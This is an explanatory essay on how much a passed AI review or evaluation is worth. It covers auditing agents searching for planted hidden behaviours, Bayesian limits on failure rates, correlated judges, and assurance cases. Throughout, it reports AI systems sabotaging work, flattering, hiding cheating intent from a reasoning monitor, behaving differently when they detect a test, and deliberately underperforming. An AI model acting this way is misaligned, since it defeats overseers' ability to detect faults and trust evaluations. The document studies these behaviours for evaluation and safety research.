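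*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes an independent audit of the whole set that found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. This is lower than OpenAI's estimate, but it would not include tasks that are too easy to pass. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

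### Auditing agents and hidden behaviours

An auditing agent has a harder job than a judge because it has to find the incriminating case as well as recognise it. *AuditBench* measures how often auditing agents succeed. Its researchers planted each of the 14 behaviours in four copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. Two copies learned the behaviour from conversations that displayed it, and two from 40,000 invented documents that described it. Both copies in each pair were then trained not to confess, one more strongly than the other.

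The auditing agent, which runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigates a model until the agent has written 25,000 tokens. It then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and succeeds if another language model judges any of them correct. The agent audited each model 16 times with each set of tools.

| Tools added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
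| Writing the user's next message, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of a reply, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools use a second language model to write many varied prompts. The same techniques gave no benefit when the agent had to write its own prompts, partly because it seldom used them well. The agent never tried raw text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Some tools made the agent worse. Models with altered activations often reported having faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time following up these reports.

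How the researchers planted the behaviour mattered about as much as which tool was used. The average success rate across all tools was 51.3% on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, and 22.2% on models trained on conversations and given the stronger training. The best tool found the behaviour in 86.6% of its runs on the first group. On the second group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

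The agent sometimes saw a behaviour but failed to identify it. One model became more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery. Other behaviours appeared only in particular circumstances. One model gave nothing but praise to people who said they worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely found this in ordinary conversation. When a tool made the model write users' messages, some of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs in the copies with weaker training against confession.

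These success rates cannot be converted directly into miss rates for a pass-or-fail review. Every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour, so the agent does not have to determine whether there is something to find, and it is not penalised for nine wrong guesses. With no clean models, the benchmark also cannot measure false alarms. An agent that had to choose between pass and fail might do better or worse.

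Anthropic reported on three earlier agents in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025). The first played the game that three of the four human teams had won, and found the hidden goal in 13% of its attempts. Running many copies and combining their findings raised this to 42%. The second wrote tests for a behaviour a researcher specified, and 88% of its attempts produced a test that could distinguish models with the behaviour from models without it. The third held hundreds of conversations with each model and found seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

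The figures of 13% and 42% come from repeated attempts at one fault in one model, so they measure how reliably the agent finds that fault, not what share of faults it would find. Anthropic also developed the agent on the same game, and warns that the results may therefore not be representative. The seven-out-of-ten result covers different faults, but the sample is small. A reviewer that catches half of all such faults would still find at least seven of ten about one time in six.

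In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested an auditing agent paired with a human researcher (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and prepared two benign versions for comparison. The agent produced about 2,100 test conversations from about 700 starting instructions. A researcher who does this job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to label each of the five models as a saboteur or as benign. He identified all three saboteurs, putting the chance of sabotage at over 97% for each of them and below 50% for the benign models.

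Working alone, the agent identified only one of the three sabotaging models. It nearly always recorded the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but left it out of its overall report on the other two models, whose average scores looked no worse than the benign models'. The person found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations. Treutlein and colleagues say that the agent would have succeeded alone if the benign models had behaved as well as the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

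Catching three saboteurs out of three is also weak evidence about the miss rate, since an auditor with a 50% miss rate would catch three in a row one time in eight. The auditor knew what kind of fault to look for, and the saboteurs had no training in concealment. The researchers expect sabotage to be much harder to detect if it resembles honest mistakes or if the model recognises an audit.

### What a pass does to the odds

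To work out what a pass is worth, a reader needs the probability of a fault before the review as well as the reviewer's error rates. Let *p* be that prior probability, *m* the miss rate for faulty systems and *a* the false-alarm rate. By Bayes' theorem,

*P*(fault | pass) = *pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*))

Suppose 20% of systems have learned a shortcut, and the reviewer fails 5% of the systems that haven't. If it catches 70% of shortcuts, then out of 1,000 systems it passes 60 of the 200 with a shortcut and 760 of the 800 without one. A system that passes then has a 60/820, or about 7%, chance of having a shortcut. If the reviewer catches only 13% of shortcuts, it passes 174 of the 200, and the chance is 174/934, or about 19%, which is barely lower than the 20% before the review.

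The 70% and 13% match the results of two of Anthropic's agents, but the 20% prior and the 5% false-alarm rate are only assumptions. The false-alarm rate has little effect on the probability that a shortcut remains after a pass. If it were 30%, a pass from the reviewer with the 70% catch rate would still reduce that probability to about 10%. The prior matters much more. Where training nearly always produces a shortcut, as with BERT and word overlap, the prior might be 95%, and a pass from the same reviewer, with 5% false alarms, would reduce it only to 86%. To bring a 20% prior down to 1%, a reviewer would have to catch about 96% of shortcuts, which is higher than the average for any auditing agent in these trials.

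An average catch rate can also hide which faults remain. Suppose the 20% consists of a 10% chance of constant flattery, which the reviewer always catches, and a 10% chance of special treatment for one group of users, which it never catches. The reviewer's average catch rate is then 50%. After a pass, the chance of flattery is zero and the chance of special treatment has risen slightly, to about 12%. By Mayo's standard, the review severely tested for flattery but did not test for special treatment.

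### Asking more reviewers

If one judge misses 30% of faults, a second judge with the same miss rate might seem to reduce the misses to 9%. This calculation assumes that the judges' mistakes are independent, and several studies have found that they are not. A standard formula converts *n* judges into an effective number of independent ones:

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together.

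*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, used 21 judge configurations. Their average correlation was 0.36, so together they were worth about 2.6 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the figure above 2.8. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) used nine judges from seven model families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and found that they provided about two votes' worth of information. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges compared pairs of answers and were worth about 3.5 independent votes, even when all ten agreed.

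Choosing judges from different developers helps somewhat. In SynthAVE, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that the shared errors were not explained by model family, instruction wording or training seed. Panels can still be worth having, since the one in SynthAVE did better than any of its members.

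Suppose two judges each miss 30% of shortcuts and have a 5% false-alarm rate, with a correlation of 0.36 between their misses and between their false alarms. The chance that both miss the same shortcut is 0.3² + 0.36 × 0.3 × 0.7, or about 17%, nearly twice the 9% for independent judges. One pass reduces the probability of a shortcut from the 20% prior to 7%. A second pass reduces it to about 4%, compared with 2% if the judges were independent. None of the three studies measured errors in detecting shortcuts or reward hacking, so the correlation for that task could be higher or lower.

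### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, in which case these catch rates overstate how often the reviewer would catch faults in a newly trained system. The AuditBench researchers trained each behaviour into a finished model with a short, narrow round of extra training, and they cite evidence that such training changes a small, recognisable part of a network's internal representations. A fault that developed gradually throughout training might leave no such trace. In the game with the 52 grader errors, a small part of the training data accounted for everything wrong with the model, and Anthropic warns against expecting this in practice. Treutlein and colleagues' agent obtained some confessions by forcing the first words of a reply, which may work only on models trained the way theirs were.

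Planted faults can also be harder to find, because researchers often train models to conceal them. According to the announcement of *AuditBench*, models trained on documents confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts before they were trained not to confess, and about 2% after the stronger version of that training. The CoinRun agent did not conceal its fault, and anyone who moved the coin could see the agent run past it. But nobody could have asked the agent to confess, and a language model that relies on word overlap may be unable to report that it does.

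The faults in these trials also differ in kind from most of the shortcuts in earlier experiments. Flattery and sabotage are easy to recognise as bad once somebody sees them, whereas a wrong diagnosis based on a hospital's metal token looks like any other wrong diagnosis. To find this shortcut, a reviewer would have to notice a pattern across many scans. Treutlein and colleagues say that their agents have not been effective at investigations like this, which compare average performance across tasks. So the 70% in the calculation may be too high for shortcuts, even if it is about right for planted behaviours.

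Studying natural faults avoids the problem of whether planted faults resemble real ones, but nobody has a complete list of natural faults. EvilGenie could count only the hacks that somebody caught. SpecBench likewise shows only the failures that its hidden tests of combined features detect.

Comparing two reviewers' findings gives a rough estimate of how many faults both have missed. Suppose one finds ten faults in a set of programs, another finds eight, and four are on both lists. The first reviewer caught half of the second's faults, so it may have caught about half of all the faults, which would make 20 in total. The two lists contain 14 different faults, leaving six that neither found. This estimate assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent. If they tend to notice the same faults, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low, by an amount that cannot be calculated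 from the two lists alone.

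## What is a pass worth if the system has adapted to the review?

Trials with planted or natural faults measure how often a reviewer catches faults that its own verdicts did not influence. Developers often use those verdicts to train a system or to choose which version to release, so the reviewer's mistakes may have shaped the final version. A system may also behave differently when its input contains signs of a test. In either case, the behaviour under review is no longer a fair sample of what the system does elsewhere, and the catch rate measured in those trials may no longer apply.

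### The best of a thousand candidates

Suppose a developer trains 1,000 versions of a system, whose true success rates average 80% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The developer tests each version on its own 400 random cases, which adds random error with a standard deviation of another 2 points. If both quantities are normally distributed, the expected true rate of a version that scores *s* is

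80 + *r*(*s* − 80), where *r* = 2² / (2² + 2²) = ½

The highest of the 1,000 scores will be about 89%, so the formula gives an estimate of about 84.6% for the winner's true rate. Choosing the top scorer was worthwhile, since it is nearly five points better than the average version, but its score overstates its true rate by about as much. Testing the winner on fresh cases removes this bias, because its luck on the original cases doesn't carry over.

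Testing on fresh cases does not help with mistakes the reviewer makes consistently. A reviewer that gives high marks to confident wrong answers will do so on new questions too, and choosing versions of the system by the reviewer's marks will favour those that answer confidently.

A pass is also weaker evidence if the developer can revise and resubmit a rejected system. In the earlier example, 20% of systems had a shortcut, and the reviewer caught 70% of shortcuts and rejected 5% of sound systems, so 7% of passing systems had a shortcut. If the developer discards each rejected system and trains an unrelated one, the figure stays at 7% however many attempts it takes. Suppose instead that the developer submits each system up to five times, revising it after each rejection, that the revisions never remove the shortcut, and that the reviewer's errors are independent between attempts. A system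 with the shortcut then passes with probability 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%. Of 1,000 systems, about 166 with the shortcut and nearly all of the 800 without it will pass, so about 17% of passing systems will have the shortcut.

Training a system on the reviewer's verdicts can make a pass uninformative. If the reviewer always catches flattery but never catches special treatment of one group of users, training can remove the flattery and leave the special treatment. Every system then passes, whether or not it has the remaining fault, so a pass doesn't change the probability that the fault is there.

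Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found a similar effect in real models in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They trained a model on coding tasks while a second model read its written reasoning and penalised signs of cheating. Under strong pressure, the model still cheated at a significant rate, but its reasoning no longer revealed the intent. The researchers recommended that developers avoid putting such pressure on a model's written reasoning, so that it stays useful for monitoring.

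Another precaution is a second reviewer whose verdicts nobody uses for training or selection. It helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the first reviewer's, and language-model judges make many of the same errors. If the developer revises a system until the second reviewer passes it, that reviewer has become part of the training too.

### Reusing a test set

Selection can mislead even when every test answer is correct. If a developer fixes *k* candidates before seeing any results and scores them all on the same *n* random cases, then with probability at least 1 − δ every score lies within

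√(ln(2*k*/δ) / 2*n*)

of the candidate's true success rate. For 1,000 candidates, 10,000 cases and δ = 0.05, the margin is 2.3 percentage points. This guarantee fails if the developer designs each candidate after seeing earlier scores. Those scores contain information about the particular cases in the test set, and later candidates can come to fit the peculiarities of those cases.

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues illustrated this in *The Reusable Holdout* (2015), using artificial data with random labels. An analyst who selected features partly by their results on the test set produced a rule that scored over 60% on that set, although no rule could beat 50% on new cases. Their remedy puts a program between the developer and the test set. If a candidate scores about the same on the training data and the test set, the program returns only the training score, which reveals very little about the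 test cases. Otherwise, it returns the test score with random noise added.

Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt's *The Ladder* (2015) proposed a simpler rule for public competitions. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. Most submissions therefore reveal little, and the possible error in the best score grows very slowly with the number of submissions.

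Reuse may do less harm in practice than these worst cases suggest. Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, examined more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting to the test sets. But an automated search that submits thousands of candidates might extract more information from its scores than human competitors do.

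### Can models tell a test from real use?

Evaluation awareness is a system's ability to tell, from cues in its input, that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in 12 language models using 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the conversation served a real need, and scored the transcript by the share of answers that pointed to a test.

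For a random pair of transcripts, one of each kind, the models gave the test transcript the higher score from 76% (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 89% (Claude Opus 4.6) of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit on what the models would notice unprompted, if the models answered honestly. The transcripts also came from public sources. About 44% of the real ones showed agents at work, compared with 24% of the test ones, so the models may partly have been sorting conversations by type.

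A model's activations can differ between tests and real use even if its answers never mention a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that a simple classifier could separate benchmark prompts from real users' prompts in all six open models they studied, with a score above 0.7 on the same scale. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to one benchmark showed no sign of awareness, and the classifier's score for a prompt hardly predicted whether the response would mention a test. Searching responses for mentions of a test will therefore miss some cases where a model recognises one, although the classifier may also have detected differences in subject matter.

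Larger models are not always more aware of being tested. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, found that the internal signal of this awareness fell from 0.76 at two billion parameters to 0.59 at 27 billion in Google's Gemma 2 family. Recent reports on frontier models, however, mostly show increases. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to near the level of American models within months.

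Anthropic has also tried to measure whether awareness of being tested affects what a model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the company's results for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of automated audit transcripts, evidence from inside the model linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema objects that the company gives almost no estimate of how the choices changed, or in which direction. Without that, a reader can't tell whether to adjust the audit's results up or down.

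### Does recognition change behaviour?

Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respect warnings when working as coding agents. They compared the results with the models' behaviour in similar real cases from OpenAI's logs. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. People usually worry about the opposite, that a model will behave better in a test than in use.

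The models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0–83.7% of test runs and 4.6–23.5% of real ones. Success seems to have depended more on how they interpreted the test than on whether they recognised it as one. Runs succeeded 61.3% of the time when the model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when it took the test to be about resisting malicious instructions. The researchers caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately, so differences between the cases may explain some of the gap between test and real runs.

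Experiments that change only the model's awareness of being tested avoid this problem. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment that added one sentence to a prompt, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. A reviewer who accepted a cheating rate of up to 10% would pass Fable 5.2 with the sentence and fail it without. However, peralice calls the experiment very tentative. The added sentence may have worked partly as an instruction to behave well, and the task was artificial with or without it.

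Researchers can also suppress a model's internal signs of awareness that it is being tested. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that this modestly increased the model's cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions, with limited effects on other tests. Anthropic suggests that the model may behave worse when it does not detect a test, or that suspicion of a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case that suspicion would also protect real users. If the second explanation is right, the test results would be a better guide to deployment than the experiment suggests.

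Findings also conflict on how much a model's stated awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. Bharadwaj describes work by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute in which this awareness inflated measured safety. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another study in which it had little effect on behaviour, and a third in which recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it varied independently. A high rate of recognition is therefore a reason to measure directly how much behaviour changes.

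### What compliance in a test identifies

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a theorem about systems whose behaviour can depend on such cues. It has three assumptions:

1. The reviewer sees behaviour in only a finite set of situations.
2. The policies the system might have learned include some that respond to cues correlated with the review.
3. Two of these policies behave identically in every reviewed situation and differently elsewhere.

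Any given set of review results is then equally likely under either policy, so no test of behaviour in those situations can distinguish them. Compliance shows only that the system has one of the policies that behave that way under review.

The conclusion follows almost immediately from the third assumption. The earlier rival *g* already satisfies that assumption without any awareness of tests. Evaluation awareness adds a rival that is more probable and more harmful. A policy that follows the intended rule only when a test cue is present takes just one condition to describe, and it could be wrong in most of deployment. In Srivastava's terms, the fault depends on the absence of the cue, a condition that a recognisable review never samples.

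To show that such a policy can exist in a language model, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. He trained it to output the label "refuse" after an introduction that announced an evaluation and "comply" after one that announced deployment. On new prompts with the same two introductions, the model output the trained label every time. When he reworded the introductions, it output the intended label in only 459 of 2,880 cases, and in two thirds of cases it output no valid label.

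The example shows that ordinary fine-tuning can produce a model whose behaviour under one introduction does not reveal its behaviour under another. Santos-Grueiro trained the switch deliberately, so the example doesn't show that normal training produces such models. Rewording an introduction usually broke the switch, so the model also had no general ability to recognise tests. He presents the example as an existence proof and says his theorem is not a universal impossibility result.

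### When a pass means that the system failed

Some safety reviews check that a system cannot do something dangerous, so the reviewer gives a pass when the system fails the tasks. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, argues that behavioural tests can't establish this inability unless the system succeeds at every task it is able to do.

His argument starts from the distinctions a system can draw. If two inputs look the same to a system, it must answer them identically, and if no answer is right for both, it will get at least one wrong. A system that succeeds on both has therefore shown that it can tell them apart. But failure doesn't show that a system can't tell them apart, because a system that can may still answer as though it couldn't. If it exactly reproduces the answers of a weaker system, every behavioural test will give the same results for both, however strict the examiner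 or hard the questions.

The proof treats a system as a fixed function with no memory. It shows that exact imitation is possible in principle, but not that a given model could work out what the weaker system would answer. An imperfect imitation can differ from the original in ways a reviewer can find, though a difference alone does not prove concealment.

Researchers can also change the system, but the theorem then no longer applies. Mahran discusses experiments on models instructed to underperform. Adding random noise to the models' weights significantly raised their scores in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark. In other experiments, fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often recovered an ability that researchers had trained a model to withhold. Like other planted faults, this concealment may have been easier to undo than concealment that arose on its own.

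### Disguised tests and records of real use

Reviewers could try to make tests look like real use, and if they succeed, the benefit can be calculated. Suppose a system misbehaves in 30% of real cases and never in tests. On an equal mix of the two, guessing "real" when it misbehaves and "test" otherwise will be right 65% of the time. So if no method can tell tests from real use with more than 55% accuracy on that mix, the two rates of misbehaviour can differ by at most 10 percentage points. Santos-Grueiro derives a similar limit from the amount of information the context reveals.

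Current tests are far from that standard. Claude Opus 4.6's score of 0.89 on Li and colleagues' transcripts implies that some cut-off would classify an equal mix of them correctly at least 76% of the time. The same calculation then leaves room for a gap of 53 points. (The actual gap could be zero, since a model may recognise a test and behave as usual.)

Some evidence suggests that better test design can make models less aware that they are being evaluated. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness in open models depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was. Removing instructions that prompted models to reflect on their own thinking eliminated it, even in capable models. But according to Infobae, OpenAI found that models could recognise simulations built from real conversations if the simulated tools gave inconsistent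 responses, and that a setting realistic enough for one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic now builds some tests from real internal transcripts but does not intend to rely on realism alone.

A reviewer who examines records of actual use has no tests to disguise. If the reviewer selects the records at random after the system has acted, the input cannot indicate which cases will be reviewed. If 300 such records contain no faults, and the reviewer would have recognised any fault, we can be 95% confident that the fault rate in that period was below 1%.

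This evidence arrives only after people have used the system, which is too late to prevent an irreversible failure. A gradual release limits how many people a fault can reach in the meantime. The reviewer's miss rate also still applies, since the record of a wrong diagnosis may look like that of a right one until somebody learns what happened to the patient.

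## What can a pass honestly claim?

A reviewer who finds no faults in 300 random records of real use can put the fault rate below 1% without knowing which rule the system learned. A pass before release can also support an upper limit on the fault rate if the calculation accounts for the reviewer's mistakes and for differences between reviewed cases and deployed ones. Both corrections weaken the limit, and sometimes the pass can't support any limit after them.

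### From clean checks to a failure rate

Let *p* be the share of the reviewed distribution on which a system fails. The chance that *n* independent checks include no failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which equals 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

When every check passes, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of checks. (The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded.) After 1,000 clean checks the limit is 0.3%, because any higher failure rate would have produced a clean run less than one time in 20. A single failure in the 1,000 checks raises the limit to about 0.47%.

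The 95% describes the reliability of the method. It is not the probability that this particular system fails less than 0.3% of the time, although the two are almost equal for someone who initially considered every failure rate equally likely. Someone with good reason to expect a rare fault should be less confident.

A reviewer that notices 60% of failures reports one with probability 0.6*p* on each check, so the limit becomes 3/(0.6*n*), or 0.5%. The 60% is an estimate. If it comes from a trial in which the reviewer caught 12 of 20 planted failures, the true catch rate could be as low as 39%. Allowing for that raises the limit to about 0.8% and the overall chance of error to as much as 10%. The catch rate also has to apply to the failures this system produces, because a reviewer may catch nearly all faults of one kind and none of another.

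Deployment may also contain a different mix of cases. If no kind of case is more than *B* times as common in deployment as in review, then failures can't be more than *B* times as common either. For a reviewer that notices a share *c* of failures,

deployment failure rate ≤ 3*B* / (*cn*)

| Situation | Limit after 1,000 clean checks |
|---|---|
| Perfect reviewer, no shift | 0.3% |
| Reviewer notices 60% of failures, no shift | 0.5% |
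| The same reviewer, some cases up to 3 times as common | 1.5% |
| The same reviewer, some cases up to 10 times as common | 5% |
| The same reviewer, some cases up to 500 times as common | None (the formula gives 250%) |

A rare condition can easily produce a factor of 500. Suppose a condition holds in one reviewed case in 10,000 and in 5% of deployment cases, and the system always fails under it. As with snow on the test trips, 1,000 checks will miss the condition about 90% of the time. The system will then usually pass, even though its true failure rate in deployment is at least 5%, more than 16 times the uncorrected limit. With *B* = 500, the corrected limit is 150% even for a perfect reviewer, so it doesn't rule out any failure rate.

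A reviewer who knows about the condition can test it separately. If 300 checks under the condition are clean, the failure rate there is below 1%. With 1,000 clean checks on ordinary cases, the limit on the overall failure rate is 0.95 × 0.3% + 0.05 × 1%, or about 0.34%. The chance that either limit is wrong is at most 10%. With random checks and the factor of 500, the reviewer would need nearly 450,000 clean checks to get the same overall limit.

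### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

A limit of 0.3% would be useless for an aircraft's flight controls. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss a common requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. They don't consider this requirement unreasonable, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

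They then ask what a failure-free test shows to an observer with no prior belief about the failure rate. If a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

Judging from the test alone, a system that has run without failure has an even chance of lasting as long again. To have an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, the tester must therefore first observe a billion, which takes about 114,000 years. Prior belief can shorten the test, but the conclusion then rests mostly on that belief. In one example, an observer who wants an even chance of a million hours and can test for only 1,000 must essentially believe from the start that the system will last a million.

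Finding and repairing faults brings diminishing returns. After 40 failures in the testing of one command and control system, the total test time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio had risen to 70. Testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures early, and the rest may cause failures very rarely. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault of any size, so the repaired program needs its own long failure-free run. Fine-tuning a network after a failed review calls for the same caution, because the new training can change behaviour that the earlier checks covered.

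Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculate how long it would take to test a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, the mean time to failure is about ten billion hours, so a tester running one copy would wait 1,141,550 years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, the wait would still be 114 years.

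Engineers can try to avoid such tests by having three teams write the same program and letting the three versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. At one run per second, the system's chance of failing in an hour is about one in 100 million. Butler and Finelli calculate that if the failures are not independent, that chance could be anything up to about 1%. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independent programs would. To show directly that joint failures are rare enough, testers would have to observe the combined system for as long as the original test would have taken. A developer who multiplies the miss rates of several language-model judges also assumes independence, but such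 judges often make the same mistakes.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing takes 16 days instead of a million years. Language models partly fit, because a developer can run many copies at once and collect millions of responses. If a perfect reviewer checked three million responses and found no failures, that would put the failure rate on the reviewed distribution below one in a million.

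But the reviewer is then the weak point. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back after 20 years and observed that cheap computing had made very extensive testing feasible. Confidence now depended more on whether the test equipment could be trusted, including the oracle, which decides whether each output is correct. In an automated review, the reviewer is the oracle. If it cannot recognise a kind of failure that affects one response in 1,000, running three million checks instead of 1,000 will not reveal that failure.

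### Combining tests with other evidence

Developers usually know more about a system than its test results, such as how they trained it and how similar systems behaved. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues show how to add such knowledge to the test evidence cautiously. They consider systems that act only on demand, such as emergency shutdown systems. If the tests are representative and every result is judged correctly, 4,602 demands without failure give 99% confidence that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000.

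Now suppose an expert has not yet seen any tests but is 99% confident, on other grounds, that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 2,000. The expert can't describe this belief in any more detail. Bishop and colleagues therefore assume the worst belief that fits it, which is a 99% chance that the failure rate is exactly 0.0005 and a 1% chance that the system always fails. The probability of failure on the next demand is then

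0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.010495

Nearly all of this probability comes from the 1% of doubt. Fifty demands without failure rule out a system that always fails, so the worst case is much milder and the probability falls to 0.000573, close to the expert's original figure.

The 50 tests are this informative only because they represent real use. If the expert's 1% of doubt is about whether the tests resemble deployment, passing them does not reduce it, and the cautious figure stays near 1% even after 50,000 tests.

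No number of clean tests can bring the figure below 0.0005 either, because the expert has expressed no belief about lower rates. Bishop and colleagues avoid this by letting the expert assign some probability to the system having no faults. They think an expert could sensibly do this for a simple design with some formal verification, but not for a system known to be too complex to be perfect. A large neural network is much more like the complex system, so a developer who wants a stronger claim needs better evidence from outside the tests.

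A good record is one possible source of confidence. If a development method has succeeded in all *n* of its earlier uses, Littlewood and Strigini calculate a chance of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that the next use will succeed, again for someone with no prior belief. A company whose last ten models all met its standard could claim about a 92% chance that the eleventh will too, and it would need 98 such models to claim 99%. The formula also applies only if the new model is of the same kind as the earlier ones, which is doubtful when each generation can do things the last could not.

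### A form of words

The word "passed" leaves out nearly everything a reader needs in order to apply these corrections. A fuller statement could take this form, with the italics marking what the reviewer has to fill in:

> On *range of cases*, the system has *property*, except in at most *share* of cases. The reviewer made *number and kind of checks* and missed *share* of failures in *known-answer trial*. The checks rule out *named shortcuts* but not *other named shortcuts*. The claim assumes *assumptions* and has a *figure* chance of being wrong. It lapses if *events*.

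For the hypothetical reviewer that ran the CoinRun agent on 1,000 new levels and saw it collect the coin in 980, the statement would read:

> The agent collects the coin in at least 97% of levels from the original generator, which always puts the coin at the right-hand end. The reviewer ran 1,000 levels and missed no failures, because the game records whether the agent touched the coin. The checks rule out the possibility that the agent memorised the training levels, but not that it learned to run to the wall or always move right. The claim assumes that the levels were independent random draws, and it has a less than 5% chance of being wrong. It no longer applies if anyone retrains the agent or changes where the generator puts the coin.

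Nobody who read this claim would conclude that the agent wants the coin, but they could still use the claim. Suppose a user plans to run the agent on a mixture in which 90% of levels come from the original generator and 10% have the coin somewhere else. Even if the agent fails every level of the second kind, the user can still expect it to collect the coin in at least 0.9 × 97%, or about 87%, of all levels.

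To claim more, the reviewer could add 300 levels in which an agent that only runs right would miss the coin. The agent that Koch and colleagues trained would soon fail. If an agent collected the coin in all 300, the reviewer could make a second statement, with a 1% limit on the failure rate for levels of that kind, and list both open shortcuts as ruled out. Other shortcuts would remain. For example, the agent could be heading for any gold-coloured object, unless the levels also contained gold objects that were not coins.

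The list of shortcuts that the review did not rule out is the easiest part of the statement to get wrong, because a reviewer can list only shortcuts that somebody has thought of. An empty list may mean that the reviewer ruled out every plausible shortcut or that nobody looked for any. The statement should therefore describe the search even when it found nothing, so that readers can judge how severe the test was for each fault that matters to them.

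### Assurance cases

Engineers in other fields already put claims of this kind into larger arguments, called assurance cases. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) defines an assurance case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system meets a requirement such as safety, security or reliability. An assurance case for safety is called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them as one way for developers of the most capable AI systems to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

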